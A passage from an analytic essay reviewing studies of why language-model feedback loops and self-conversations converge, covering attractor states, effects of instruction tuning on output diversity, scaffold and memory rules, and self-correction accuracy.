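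The explanation fits the order of events less well. A growing bias toward talk of consciousness should produce more and more such talk, but Opus 4 moved on to gratitude, then to mantras, and finally to silence. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a post that compares three explanations, considers other properties that might increase with each turn. One is simplicity, since two speakers who already agree have less and less to say. Another is self-reference, since the conversation is increasingly about itself. Growing simplicity would also account for the emoji and blank messages of the newer Claude models, and growing self-reference would account for Mythos Preview's discussions of why it could not stop. Neither explains why the simple ending should be spiritual.

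It is also difficult to infer a model's bias from where the loop ends up. Alexander's main analogy is an image loop in which ChatGPT copied a picture hundreds of times and ended with caricatures of black people. He attributes this to a slight bias toward adding diversity, which developers may have introduced after criticism that their models drew mostly white people. But an image generator that made each copy slightly darker and browner would produce a similar sequence without any bias about people. The final portrait is consistent with both explanations, but running the loop on pictures of trees or teapots can distinguish them.

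The same difficulty applies to text. The explanation fits any destination if we can assume a slight bias toward it, so it would have worked equally well if Claude's conversations had ended in talk of football. Claude must have many slight biases, and we can't tell from the explanation which one will dominate. It need not be the largest. In the formula, a habit with a bias of 3 and a k of 0.5 settles at 6, while one with a bias of 1 and a k of 0.95 settles at 20. A tendency that hardly shows in a single answer can therefore end up stronger than an obvious one, if each copy readily picks it up from the other.

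That doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 designs frameworks and Claude Opus 4 wrote about cosmic unity, or why the spiritual ending disappeared from later Claude models, which Anthropic presumably still wanted to be warm and curious. The bias may have shrunk, the models may have begun to mirror each other less, or another habit may have become stronger than the bias. Transcripts would look much the same in all three cases.

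Researchers could test the explanation by estimating b and k before running the loop. They would estimate b by counting how often a trait appears in single replies to neutral messages, and k by sending the model messages with more or less of the trait and measuring how much of it appears in the replies. Doing this for a dozen traits in several models would predict where each model settles. The explanation would gain a good deal of support if these predictions included the frameworks for GPT-5.2 and the Sanskrit for Opus 4.

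## What instruction tuning contributes

Shapiro concluded from his GPT-3 runs that instruction-tuned models converge and base models do not. Later evidence supports only part of this. Tuning usually narrows the range of answers a model gives to one prompt, and it influences what a loop converges to. But base models converge too, often by repeating the same words. More tuning doesn't always increase convergence, since loops can converge less after one stage of training than they did after an earlier stage.

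### How each stage can narrow a model

Tuning has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example answers. If the examples come from only a few sources, the model learns their habits along with the content. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for example by checking a sum or running code. If one way of solving a problem is rewarded more reliably than the others, it can displace them.

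Preference training could narrow a model even if the raters were careful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text, so a typical answer tends to beat an unusual one of the same quality. In their analysis, the tuned model chooses among equally good answers with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how firmly training holds the model to its base version. Suppose a base model proposes a library 50% of the time, a park 30% and a swimming pool 20%, and all three are equally good. If γ is 4, the tuned model proposes the library 87% of the time, the park 11% and the pool 2%. Lowering the base model's temperature to 0.25 would have the same effect if the model sampled whole answers instead of individual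 tokens.

To test for this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so the raters may have been rewarding better writing as well as familiarity.

### How much variety each stage removes

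In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish the version from each training stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter version and calculated the average embedding distance between those answers. They compared three training routes. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and learned to do so from the outputs of two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage.

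| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Instruct route began from the fine-tuned Think model, and further fine-tuning on broader examples raised diversity from 38% to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore think the training data matter at least as much as the method. The RL-Zero result also suggests that reinforcement learning need not reduce diversity much, though the RL-Zero models gained less from training in some areas. A model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the final Think and Instruct models.

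Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but 38% on one of the coding tests.

Models from different developers can also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, produced two main ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Of the 750 answers, 80.5% contained a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. They also found that the original measure of similarity was too easy to satisfy. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas scored above its main threshold, because answers to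 the same prompt share vocabulary and format. Pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often, so shared vocabulary and format don't explain all of the similarity. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from tuning, because base models also learn from text that describes time as a river.

None of these results comes from a loop, and a narrow range of answers to one prompt does not guarantee that a loop will converge. Konwinski's Fibonacci program, for example, kept producing new outputs at temperature 0. Convergence also requires different prompts to lead to similar outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite more relevant earlier work, which found that tuning on human feedback made outputs less varied across different prompts as well as for the same prompt.

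### OLMo loops at successive stages

The informal experiment that paired copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok also tested OLMo, this time the 32-billion-parameter version. The experimenter had two copies of each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) talk to each other in five conversations, apparently one for each of the five opening prompts.

After 1,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, the copies were repeating a list of ways they could help, followed by a growing chain of postscripts such as "P.P.P.P.S. I'm ready whenever you are!" After 6,000 updates, all five conversations settled into word-for-word repetition. The experimenter calls these two-step cycles, and some conversations in this stage were. In one, a copy kept denying that it had personal desires and the other kept thanking it for its understanding. But in the published example from update 6,000, both copies send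 the same paragraph, beginning "You're very welcome!", so that conversation reached a fixed point.

The conversations looped less after preference training, and the copies wrote a programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward. The conversations were richest early in reinforcement learning, when they covered physics, gene editing and glowing squid. By update 2,300, four of the five had shrunk to brief meditative messages such as "(Just being. Together.)". The released model's conversations were more mixed. Two were meditative, while another was still making progress on the question of why nobody has found alien life.

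The effect of tuning therefore depends on the stage and on what we measure. Preference training made the loops more varied in this experiment but reduced the variety of single answers in the smaller Instruct model. One possible reason is that the larger model learned what to say later in a conversation, even as its first replies became more uniform. This assumes that its preference data included conversations of several turns, as the smaller model's did. The meditative endings are harder to explain, because the stage where they appeared rewarded answers that a program could check, which would not include replies like "Just being".

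Five conversations per checkpoint are too few for precise comparisons. Five locked conversations out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. If the late checkpoint and the released model were equally likely to turn meditative, a gap of four to two or larger would still appear about a quarter of the time. The experimenter judged the conversations by reading them. The experimenter also reports no conversations between base models, so the results show how loops changed during tuning but not how they differed from base-model loops.

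### How base models settle

Base models have long had a reputation for repeating themselves. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied this in *From Loops to Oops* with prompts that ask for more facts than exist, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings. After naming the five real colours, a model has to stop, repeat itself or make something up. Small base models mostly repeated themselves, while larger and instruction-tuned models invented more. Within a single answer, models moved in the opposite direction, from correct facts to invented ones and then to repetition.

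Ivgi and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token each time, which encourages repetition. Random sampling reduced the repetition but led to more invented facts. A base model and a tuned model may therefore both stop adding true information, even though the base model's output visibly repeats and the tuned model's output keeps changing.

Later work suggests that repetition has more than one cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares repetition that develops after ordinary text with repetition encouraged by examples in the prompt, and finds that different parts of the network contribute to each. The remedy for a loop may therefore depend on what caused it.

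In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) looked for fixed points in 17 pretrained models. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took its most probable next token, using only the latest two tokens as input. In eight models, at least 30% of the starts ended on a token that the model then repeated forever, and at least 30% ended on the same token. The training data did not fully determine the outcome. The Pythia and GPT-Neo models learned from the same collection of text, and most of them tended to produce a line break, but only the Pythia models kept repeating it.

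Vera Zúñiga's companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), compares a matched pair of models with and without instruction tuning. Tuning raised the score on an instruction-following test by 60.5 points but did not change the type of fixed-point behaviour. Adding nine tokens to the start of the input could change the type. This is evidence against tuning as the main cause of settling, but it comes from one pair of models with a context of only two tokens. When the context was extended to 16 tokens, the fixed points disappeared in four of six models. A loop that passes on whole paragraphs could behave quite differently.

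There is also evidence that tuning narrows ordinary text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4. Tuning reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 likely openings and the tuned model two or three.

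But Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually fell as an answer continued, in both base and tuned models and largely regardless of the task. Inserting unexpected text could reverse the fall for a while. Starting a base model's answer with a few words in an assistant's style made the branching factor drop quickly. Tuning may therefore make a model more likely to begin the kinds of text that the base model would already continue in only a few ways. A loop that keeps its history in the prompt could have the same effect on a base model once enough text of that kind has accumulated.

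### Counting words that sound like goals

In an informal pilot study, an experimenter looked for signs of goal-seeking in the base version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The experimenter fed the model's output back to it under different headers, ranging from no text to "User: Hello", for at least 20 iterations per header. With an empty or one-token header, the outputs had no structure. Under the header "You are a helpful assistant.", the model repeated that sentence, and later outputs included "I will fire my entire staff." and "You are the world."

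The experimenter measured goal-seeking language by using regular expressions to search the outputs for text patterns. Some patterns matched statements of a role, such as "I am an assistant", and others matched signs of initiative, such as "let's", "I will", "goal" or a line that starts with a number. The experimenter combined the results into a single score.

The published patterns for initiative match "I will fire my entire staff", and would also match a numbered recipe or a report of a goal in football. The pattern for roles misses the endlessly repeated "You are a helpful assistant" because it does not allow for the word "helpful". The town loop from earlier would score zero even if it returned to the library after every interruption, because its plans contain none of the listed phrases. More elaborate patterns would fix some of these errors, but counting words in isolated outputs cannot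 measure goal-seeking, which is a relation between what a system does and what happens around it.

The comparison between base and tuned models is even weaker. The tuned version appears only in the control runs, and text from the command-line program contaminated those. The experimenter argues that the stray text made little difference, because the base model's control runs matched the patterns only once in 20 repeats of 20 steps. But a tuned model may well treat the same text as an instruction and respond like an assistant. The pilot also restored the header at every step, so the persistent role language may have come from the header rather than the loop.

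### Narrow outputs, a trained character or the chat format

A tuned model's loop might converge because the model has fewer likely outputs, because training gave it a character that keeps returning to the same subjects, or because the chat format requires a reply even when there is nothing left to say. These explanations lead to different predictions, though people often group them as "the effect of tuning".

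If outputs converge because the model's range of outputs is narrow, that range depends partly on how the prompt asks. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that asking only for many answers works about as well. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 93% with the plain request and 87% with probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot repair the loss of diversity, but they tested stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, not asking for several answers. A loop that asks for one output per step, as the town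 loop does, gets close to the most typical answer every time, even if the model could have offered others.

Measurements of models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes, support the idea of a trained character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly along an axis from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The models' default assistant was close to the professional end. Much the same axis exists in base models. Pushing a base model's activations toward the assistant end made it describe itself more often as someone like a therapist or consultant, and less often as someone with a religious purpose.

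Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The tested models stayed close to their assistant persona when discussing code or editing text, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. When the researchers artificially pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, both began to write mystical, poetic prose.

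When one copy in a self-conversation reflects on its own nature, the other receives the kind of user message that moves a model away from the assistant persona. This suggests that the spiritual endings begin when the model leaves the character Anthropic trained, whereas Scott Alexander attributes them to that character. Lu and colleagues did not test Claude or run self-conversations, so their results cannot decide between the two explanations. OLMo's loops seem to include both assistant-like behaviour and departures from it, with copies stuck in stock assistant phrases after supervised fine-tuning and in meditation after long reinforcement learning.

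Another test for a trained character is whether what a model says at the end of a loop resembles what it says outside one. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) compares the values that tuned models mention at the end of self-improvement loops with those they mention when asked plain questions, such as what they care about. All five models ended closer to their own plain answers than to those of the other models. The differences were small, between 0.03 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the plain answers typically mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 kinds of value the study counted. The loops may have brought out a character that was already there, but the measure barely distinguished one model's character from another's.

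The chat format can make a model's answers less varied even if the model does not change. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compares five tuned models' answers to the same instructions, given as plain text and in the full chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Answers were less varied with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For example, when asked for a random news item, a model wrote about many subjects in plain text but overwhelmingly about science in the template. Only labelling the speakers "user" and "assistant" also reduced variety. The format seems to cue behaviour that the model learned in tuning, so its effect is not fully separate from the trained character.

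The chat format also requires the model to reply, and this may matter more in a long conversation. In the informal experiment with OLMo, the experimenter also had one copy of a model play a human user, which gave the other copy someone to assist. Two copies of Claude began with small talk about a spreadsheet and still ended by exchanging hearts and several goodbyes. But a loop can settle without a chat format, since Shapiro's tuned GPT-3 had no conversation partner and just continued a text.

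A single experiment could compare the three explanations by running loops on a base model and its tuned version, each with and without the chat template, from many different starts. If narrow outputs are the cause, the base model's loops should settle about as fast as the tuned model's once its temperature is low enough to make its answers equally uniform. If the trained character is the cause, the tuned model should reach the same subjects without the template, and holding its activations near the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis should change which subjects it reaches. If the format is the cause, removing the template should keep the tuned model's loops from settling, without retraining. Researchers could repeat the comparison after each stage of tuning using OLMo's published checkpoints.

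## What the prompt and the memory rule contribute

Experiments on tuning change the model and keep the scaffold the same. Varying the scaffold with a fixed model is just as necessary, because what looks like a habit of the model may be a repetition of the operator's own text. Changing the scaffold often changes which outputs a loop moves toward, but some habits reappear even after the operator has tried to remove them.

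### How a scaffold can settle a loop by itself

The simplest cause of stability is the fixed text repeated in every prompt. In the town loop, the fixed text has 27 words and the plan to repair the library and open it on Sundays has 12. Under the replace rule, the operator wrote 69% of the words in the next prompt. Under the append rule, the operator's share falls as plans accumulate, to about 24% by the eighth step if each plan has 12 words. The fixed text may still have a disproportionate effect on the output, since it contains the only instructions in the prompt.

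Those instructions can also lead the model to restate its last output. When told to "write a better plan", the model has to improve the latest plan, and the easiest way to improve a plan for a library is to add to it. If the operator changed "better" to "different", the model would have to switch to another project at every step, and the loop would probably wander or alternate between a few projects. The model's apparent preference for libraries may therefore depend on the word "better".

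Summaries cause convergence by losing detail. Suppose each summary has a 99% chance of keeping the main point and an 80% chance of keeping any given minor point. After 20 steps, the main point has an 82% chance of surviving and a given minor point has a 1% chance. The text then converges on the main point even if the model has no bias toward it.

Truncation removes the oldest text first, however important it is. With a 12,000-character limit and outputs of about 600 characters each, the prompt has room for about the latest 20 outputs. The opening request drops out at around step 20 unless the fixed text repeats it. If the latest 20 outputs are all about the library, nothing in the prompt then suggests another subject. Truncation can also make a settled loop drift, if the removed text was keeping the model on its subject.

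### One model under two instructions

Tacheny tested how much the instruction matters by running one model, deepseek-r1:8b, in two loops with different fixed instructions. Both loops used the replace rule, ran for 50 steps at temperature 0.8, and started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model had to make the sentence sound "slightly more natural and fluent, while preserving the meaning exactly". In the other, it had to summarise the text in one sentence and then "negate its main idea completely in an abstract way".

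Embeddings often give unrelated sentences high similarity scores, so Tacheny rescaled the scores to match people's ratings of sentence pairs. On the new scale, at least 95% of the pairs that people consider very similar score above 0.65.

| Measure | Rewriting loop | Negating loop |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous output | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
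| Clusters found | 1 to 5 | 0 |

A cluster is a stretch of the run in which each output has a similarity score of at least 0.8 with the one before and all the outputs stay within a set distance of their centre, with brief exceptions allowed. In the rewriting loop, Tacheny found five clusters with a permitted distance of 0.1, two with 0.2 and one with 0.3. Whether the same run counts as settling in one cluster or moving slowly through five therefore depends on the distance chosen.

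The rewriting loop also changed the meaning it was supposed to preserve. "Generations" became "different eras", then "temporal boundaries", and by the last step music connected people across "cultures and time zones". The sentence grew from 11 words to 27 and gained a "shared emotional experience" that the original does not mention.

From step 20 to step 50, the outputs of Tacheny's negating loop, which he publishes in full, follow a two-step cycle in the position they take. Every even-numbered output denies that reality has a fixed truth or order, and every odd-numbered output affirms it. At step 35, for example, reality is "an objective, unchanging truth", and at step 36 it is "merely a subjective interpretation". The wording keeps changing, and the topic shifts from objectivity to order and chaos. Tacheny classes the loop as exploratory, by which he means that it keeps moving without a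 stable pattern, but that description doesn't fit the alternating positions.

His method could not have detected this cycle. He lists alternation between clusters as a possible outcome and reports that he did not observe it, but his definition of a cluster requires each output to resemble the one before. A loop that reverses its position at every step therefore has no clusters to alternate between. Comparing each output with the one two steps earlier would have been a better test.

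Kaplanski ran loops with much the same instruction on gpt-4o-mini and found the opposite. His recurrence score, which measures how often a run comes back close to an earlier output, was 0.92 for summarising and negating, 0.88 for paraphrasing, and only 0.29 for continuing a text under the append rule. The negating loops were thus among the most settled in his study. The disagreement may come partly from the measurements, because his method can place opposite claims about one subject close together.

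The two instructions clearly produced different behaviour, but partly by definition, since a model that obeys an instruction to negate a sentence will produce something unlike the previous output. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls the kind of behaviour, but he used only one model and apparently one run per instruction, which is too little to establish this. It is also unclear why the negating loop turned to the nature of reality, which neither the instruction nor the starting sentence mentions. The word "abstract" makes philosophy a likely subject, but the model could have gone on to justice or time. Running the loop on several models from several starting sentences would show whether they all end up discussing the nature of reality.

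### How often identical runs disagree

Comparing two scaffolds requires a noise floor, which is how often identical runs end in different places because of random sampling alone. Kaplanski measured one in a single-author preprint on how much new text it takes to move a settled loop.

In the main experiment, the model continued a text for 30 steps under the append rule, at temperature 0.8. The program kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, it inserted between 20 and 400 tokens from the late steps of another loop of the same type that had started from a different text. Kaplanski ran 200 such loops for each insertion length.

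To decide where a run ended, he embedded its last 4,000 characters, roughly the last six or seven outputs, and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters in 34.7% of 600 comparisons. If someone runs a loop once with each of two fixed texts and gets different endings, the texts may therefore not be the cause, since endings differ about a third of the time even when nothing has changed.

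The 34.7% figure applies only to these loops and this way of grouping their outputs. Kaplanski found only two clusters in the continuation loops when using a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. Many of the disagreements among the 12 clusters may therefore be between neighbouring parts of one large region.

His smaller pilot experiment shows another difficulty. After the program inserted an off-topic paragraph, 24% of the runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners, and 18% did after it inserted random words. Both figures are below the main experiment's noise floor, so subtracting that floor would suggest that the disturbance made the runs more alike. A noise floor is useful only if it comes from the same kind of runs, compared in the same way, as the result it is meant to correct.

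### Moving a loop and moving it for good

Inserting more text made more runs end in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. This happened in 41.5% of runs with 20 tokens, 51% with 50 and 67% with 400. Subtracting the noise floor reduces these effects to 7, 16 and 32 percentage points.

Most of these changes did not come from the loop moving when the text was inserted and then staying there. With 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately after the insertion. By the end, 32 of them (16% of all runs) were still in the new cluster, 13 had gone back to the old one, and 24 had moved to a third. Many of the other runs that ended apart from their partners may have drifted, as undisturbed runs do.

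The share of runs that moved and stayed also depends on the grouping. It was 39.5% with the method that chooses its own number of clusters and 10% with only four clusters. It was 27% when Kaplanski compared single outputs instead of the last 4,000 characters, because a sudden change in one output has less effect on a longer passage. The 16% figure is therefore not a property of the model, though lasting moves were in the minority in every version.

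The relevance of the inserted text also mattered. In the pilot, 54% of the runs ended in a different cluster after text from another loop was inserted, more than twice the share after off-topic or random text. When a model is continuing a long story about one subject, a plausible next page is apparently more likely to change the story's course than an irrelevant paragraph.

The results for dialogues are harder to interpret. When the model played both a curious user and a helpful agent, 70% of the runs ended in a different cluster when 20 tokens of off-topic text were added, and 58% did when 400 were added. Kaplanski takes this to mean that dialogues are easy to redirect. But the longer text had no greater effect, which we would expect if dialogues often ended in different clusters without any disturbance. His noise floor of 34.7% is for the continuation loops, so it doesn't show how often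 undisturbed dialogues do this.

### Clipped and full histories

Kaplanski then repeated the experiment without the 12,000-character limit, keeping the whole history in the prompt. With 400 inserted tokens, 53% of the runs changed cluster at once and ended outside their original cluster, compared with 36% in the clipped loops. With 1,500 tokens or more, the figure levelled off at between 74% and 79%. Fewer runs stayed in the exact cluster they had first moved to, with 29% doing so at 400 tokens, 51% at 1,500 and 32% at 2,000. The drop at 2,000 tokens mostly disappeared when he continued the runs to 80 steps, so stopping at step 30 probably caused it.

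He explains the difference between clipped and full histories by saying that the limit pushed the inserted text out of the prompt within 10 to 15 steps. His own figures contradict this. The history was about 10,000 characters long at step 15, and each step added about 600 more. With the insertion of about 1,600 characters, it reached roughly 20,000 by the end. The clipped loop had therefore dropped about the oldest 8,000 characters, which were the opening text and early outputs from before the insertion, and the inserted text was still in the prompt. Losing the earlier material should, if anything, have made the inserted text more influential.

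The two sets of runs also differed before the limit could have had any effect. Immediately after an insertion of 400 tokens, the history was still under the 12,000-character limit, so both programs gave the model all of it. Yet 68% of the full-history runs changed cluster, compared with 34.5% of the clipped runs, most likely because Kaplanski drew the cluster boundaries separately for each experiment. Among the runs that changed, similar shares stayed in their new cluster (43% with the full history and 46% with the clipped one).

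The principle behind his explanation is sound, but the experiment doesn't show how much it matters. At 600 characters a step, some of the inserted text would have stayed in the prompt until about step 35. A better test would run well past step 35, use the same clusters for both memory rules, and include insertions of more than 400 tokens in the clipped loops, where he tested none that long.

### When new text replaces the history

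In loops with the replace rule, more than 90% of the runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners after almost any insertion. These loops seemed extremely fragile because the inserted text replaced the model's output at step 15 and was the only text carried into the next prompt, so the old text could not influence the next output.

Kaplanski used a second version of the test to separate the two effects. In it, the program showed the model the inserted text once, alongside the existing text, and carried forward only what the model then wrote. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a different cluster from their partners. Each figure is based on 50 runs.

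| Loop | Tokens inserted | Inserted text carried forward | Inserted text shown once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, append rule | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, append rule | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replace rule | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, replace rule | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace rule | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace rule | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility therefore came from the memory rule. The append loops changed less between the two tests because the old text was still in the prompt even when the inserted text stayed there. In the replace loops, the inserted text may have had almost no effect when it was in the prompt only once. Their rates in the last column are below the noise floor of the continuation loops, and they fall as the insertion gets longer, whereas a real effect would make them rise. With 50 runs per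 figure, the fall could be chance.

Overwriting the text at step 15 effectively restarts the loop from a new text. A paraphrase loop is supposed to preserve the meaning of its input, so it should then end in a different place too. Another of Kaplanski's measurements fits this. A simple classifier that looked at step 10 of a paraphrase run predicted the run's later cluster 90% of the time when it had been trained on runs with similar starting texts, such as other philosophical prompts, but only 60% of the time on types of starting text it had not been trained on. For continuation loops, the figures were 80% and 73%. The cluster a paraphrase loop reaches therefore depends heavily on its starting subject, and a loop that takes up a new subject when the program supplies one is working as intended.

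The same thing can happen in an agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary. If one summary contains an error, the next step starts from it, with no earlier text to contradict it. Testing how easily the model changes its answers would not detect this problem.

These results come from one model. Kaplanski found the same broad differences between types of loop in gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, but he did not repeat the measurements of the noise floor, the lasting moves or the text shown once.

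### Forbidding the usual pattern

If the scaffold fully explained a habit, operators could remove the habit by changing the instructions. The experimenter whose copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks tried this with a new system prompt. The prompt listed nine prohibitions, including ones on protocols, version numbers, code, decision trees and stress-testing ideas, and ended by asking for the kind of natural conversation a person would have.

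The copies were free to discuss anything, and they began with the feeling of being busy without being satisfied. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to choose two words from a menu so that it could assign a "ten-minute move". The last turn was a set of rules for writing a rough first paragraph, such as putting a concrete noun in the second sentence. The copies were again designing a procedure for an imaginary user, though without code or version numbers.

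In three more runs, the experimenter combined the prohibitions with a request to talk about climbing. The copies stayed on climbing throughout. Without the prohibitions, they had ended by repeating two sentences about grades, so the new prompt may have prevented the repetition. The experimenter thought the copies' usual habit of designing frameworks was still visible, because they analysed in great detail how one small slip on the wall leads to the next. But keen climbers talk like that too, and if any careful analysis of causes counts as designing a framework, hardly any conversation could show that the habit had gone.

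The prohibitions may also have encouraged what they banned, because they put words such as "protocols" and "frameworks" into the prompt at every turn. To check for this, the experimenter could ban something that GPT-5.2 rarely does, such as writing poetry. If poems began to appear, the return of the frameworks would be weaker evidence of a habit.

Some patterns have also persisted through other changes to the scaffold. The models in Ko and Geiping's debates still moved to separate regions when both speakers had a neutral role, and the paraphrase loops of Wang and colleagues still alternated when the program varied the wording of the instruction. The assigned sides and one choice of words therefore can't explain these patterns, but the scaffold as a whole still might, because the neutral speakers were still in an online discussion and every version of the instruction was still to paraphrase.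 The differences between GPT-5.2, Grok and Claude under the same system prompt and openings are stronger evidence that the model itself contributes.

### A larger version of the 2022 experiment

Shapiro's six runs could not separate the model's effect from the prompt's. A larger experiment could use two models, five fixed texts, three memory rules and 20 random seeds, for a total of 600 runs. At 20 steps each, these runs would produce 12,000 outputs. With Shapiro's limit of 256 tokens per output, the models would write at most about three million tokens, plus nearly 4,000 summaries for the runs that use them.

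The two models should be a base model and its tuned version, so that they differ only in tuning. Both should continue plain text, because a chat template would change the scaffold for one of them. Shapiro's own goals would be a poor choice for the fixed texts, because one of them is to reduce suffering. A tuned model may refuse to discuss the opposite goal, increasing suffering, and 20 similar refusals would look like convergence. The goal of freedom of action avoids this problem.

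| Fixed text | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Maximise people's future freedom of action. |
| Reworded goal | Keep as many choices open to people as possible. |
| Opposite goal | Reduce the number of choices that people face. |
| Neutral text | A description of a canal, equally long |
| None | – |

All 600 runs should start from the same sentence, which should mention neither people nor choices. The memory rules would be replace, append and summary. One outside model would write all the summaries so that neither test model has an advantage. Judges would then record each output's subject and whether it favours more choices, fewer choices or neither, without knowing which model or fixed text produced it.

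A settled ending has three likely explanations. The output may repeat the prompt (a prompt echo), the model may return to its usual subject regardless of the prompt (a model default), or the prompt may affect the two models differently (an interaction).

| Comparison | Prompt echo | Model default | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and reworded goal | Same ending | Same ending | Ending may change in one model only |
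| Goal and opposite goal | Both models reverse their position | Neither model changes | One model reverses its position |
| Neutral text | Both models write about canals | Each model returns to its usual subject | One model writes about canals and the other does not |
| No fixed text | Endings scatter or follow the opening sentence | Each model returns to its usual subject | One model returns to its usual subject and the other scatters |
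| Two models with the same fixed text | Same ending | Different endings, whatever the text | Different endings for some texts only |

The opposite goal is the most informative of the five texts. If the outputs end up being about human freedom under the original goal, that fits all three explanations. But if a model still produces arguments for more choices after 20 prompts to reduce them, it is not repeating the prompt. The reworded goal tests whether the result depends on a particular phrase. The neutral text controls for length, since any fixed text of that size takes up room in the prompt and gives the model something to write about.

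Comparing the memory rules also helps distinguish a prompt echo from a strong default. If the fixed text has 60 words and each output has 190, the fixed text makes up 24% of every prompt after the first step under the replace rule. Under the append rule, its share falls below 2% by step 20. If a prompt echo depends on that share, the endings should follow the goal more closely under the replace rule. A strong default should appear under all three rules. If an ending appears only with summaries, the summarising model is a more likely cause than either of the models being tested.

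The experiment would have a noise floor for each of its 30 combinations, because the 20 runs in a combination differ only in their random seeds. But it could detect only large interactions. Suppose the goal raises the share of runs ending on freedom from 10% to 90% in the tuned model, but only from 10% to 30% in the base model. The effect is 60 points larger in the tuned model. With 20 runs per combination, chance alone could make the two effects differ by up to about 44 points (at the usual 5% level, in the worst case). Pooling the three memory rules would reduce that to about 25 points, but would hide any differences between the rules. The 12,000 outputs do not improve these margins, because the 20 outputs within a run depend on one another, so an experimenter who needs more precision should add runs rather than lengthen them.

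## Whether a settled answer is a correct one

Changing the prompt or the memory rule can show why a loop settled where it did, but not whether its answer is right. To test correctness, researchers run self-correction loops on questions with known answers, in which the model reviews its answer and then keeps or changes it. Accuracy tends to level off, sometimes above where it started and sometimes below, depending on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it replaces right answers with wrong ones.

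### Fixing and spoiling answers

Suppose that at every step the model fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. If a share aₜ of the answers is right at step t, the right answers at the next step are those that the model left alone plus those that it fixed:

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − s) aₜ + f (1 − aₜ)

This is the two-topic chain with "right" and "wrong" as the topics, so accuracy tends toward the level at which the model spoils as many answers as it fixes:

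a* = f / (f + s)

Each step multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by 1 − f − s. The table shows two loops that start at 60% accuracy.

| Step | f = 0.20, s = 0.05 | f = 0.10, s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 51% |
| 3 | 72% | 48% |
| 5 | 75% | 45% |
| 10 | 79% | 41% |
| Limit | 80% | 40% |

In both loops f and s add up to 0.25, so the gap between accuracy and its final value shrinks to 0.75 of its size at every step. The speed at which accuracy settles therefore doesn't indicate whether it is rising or falling.

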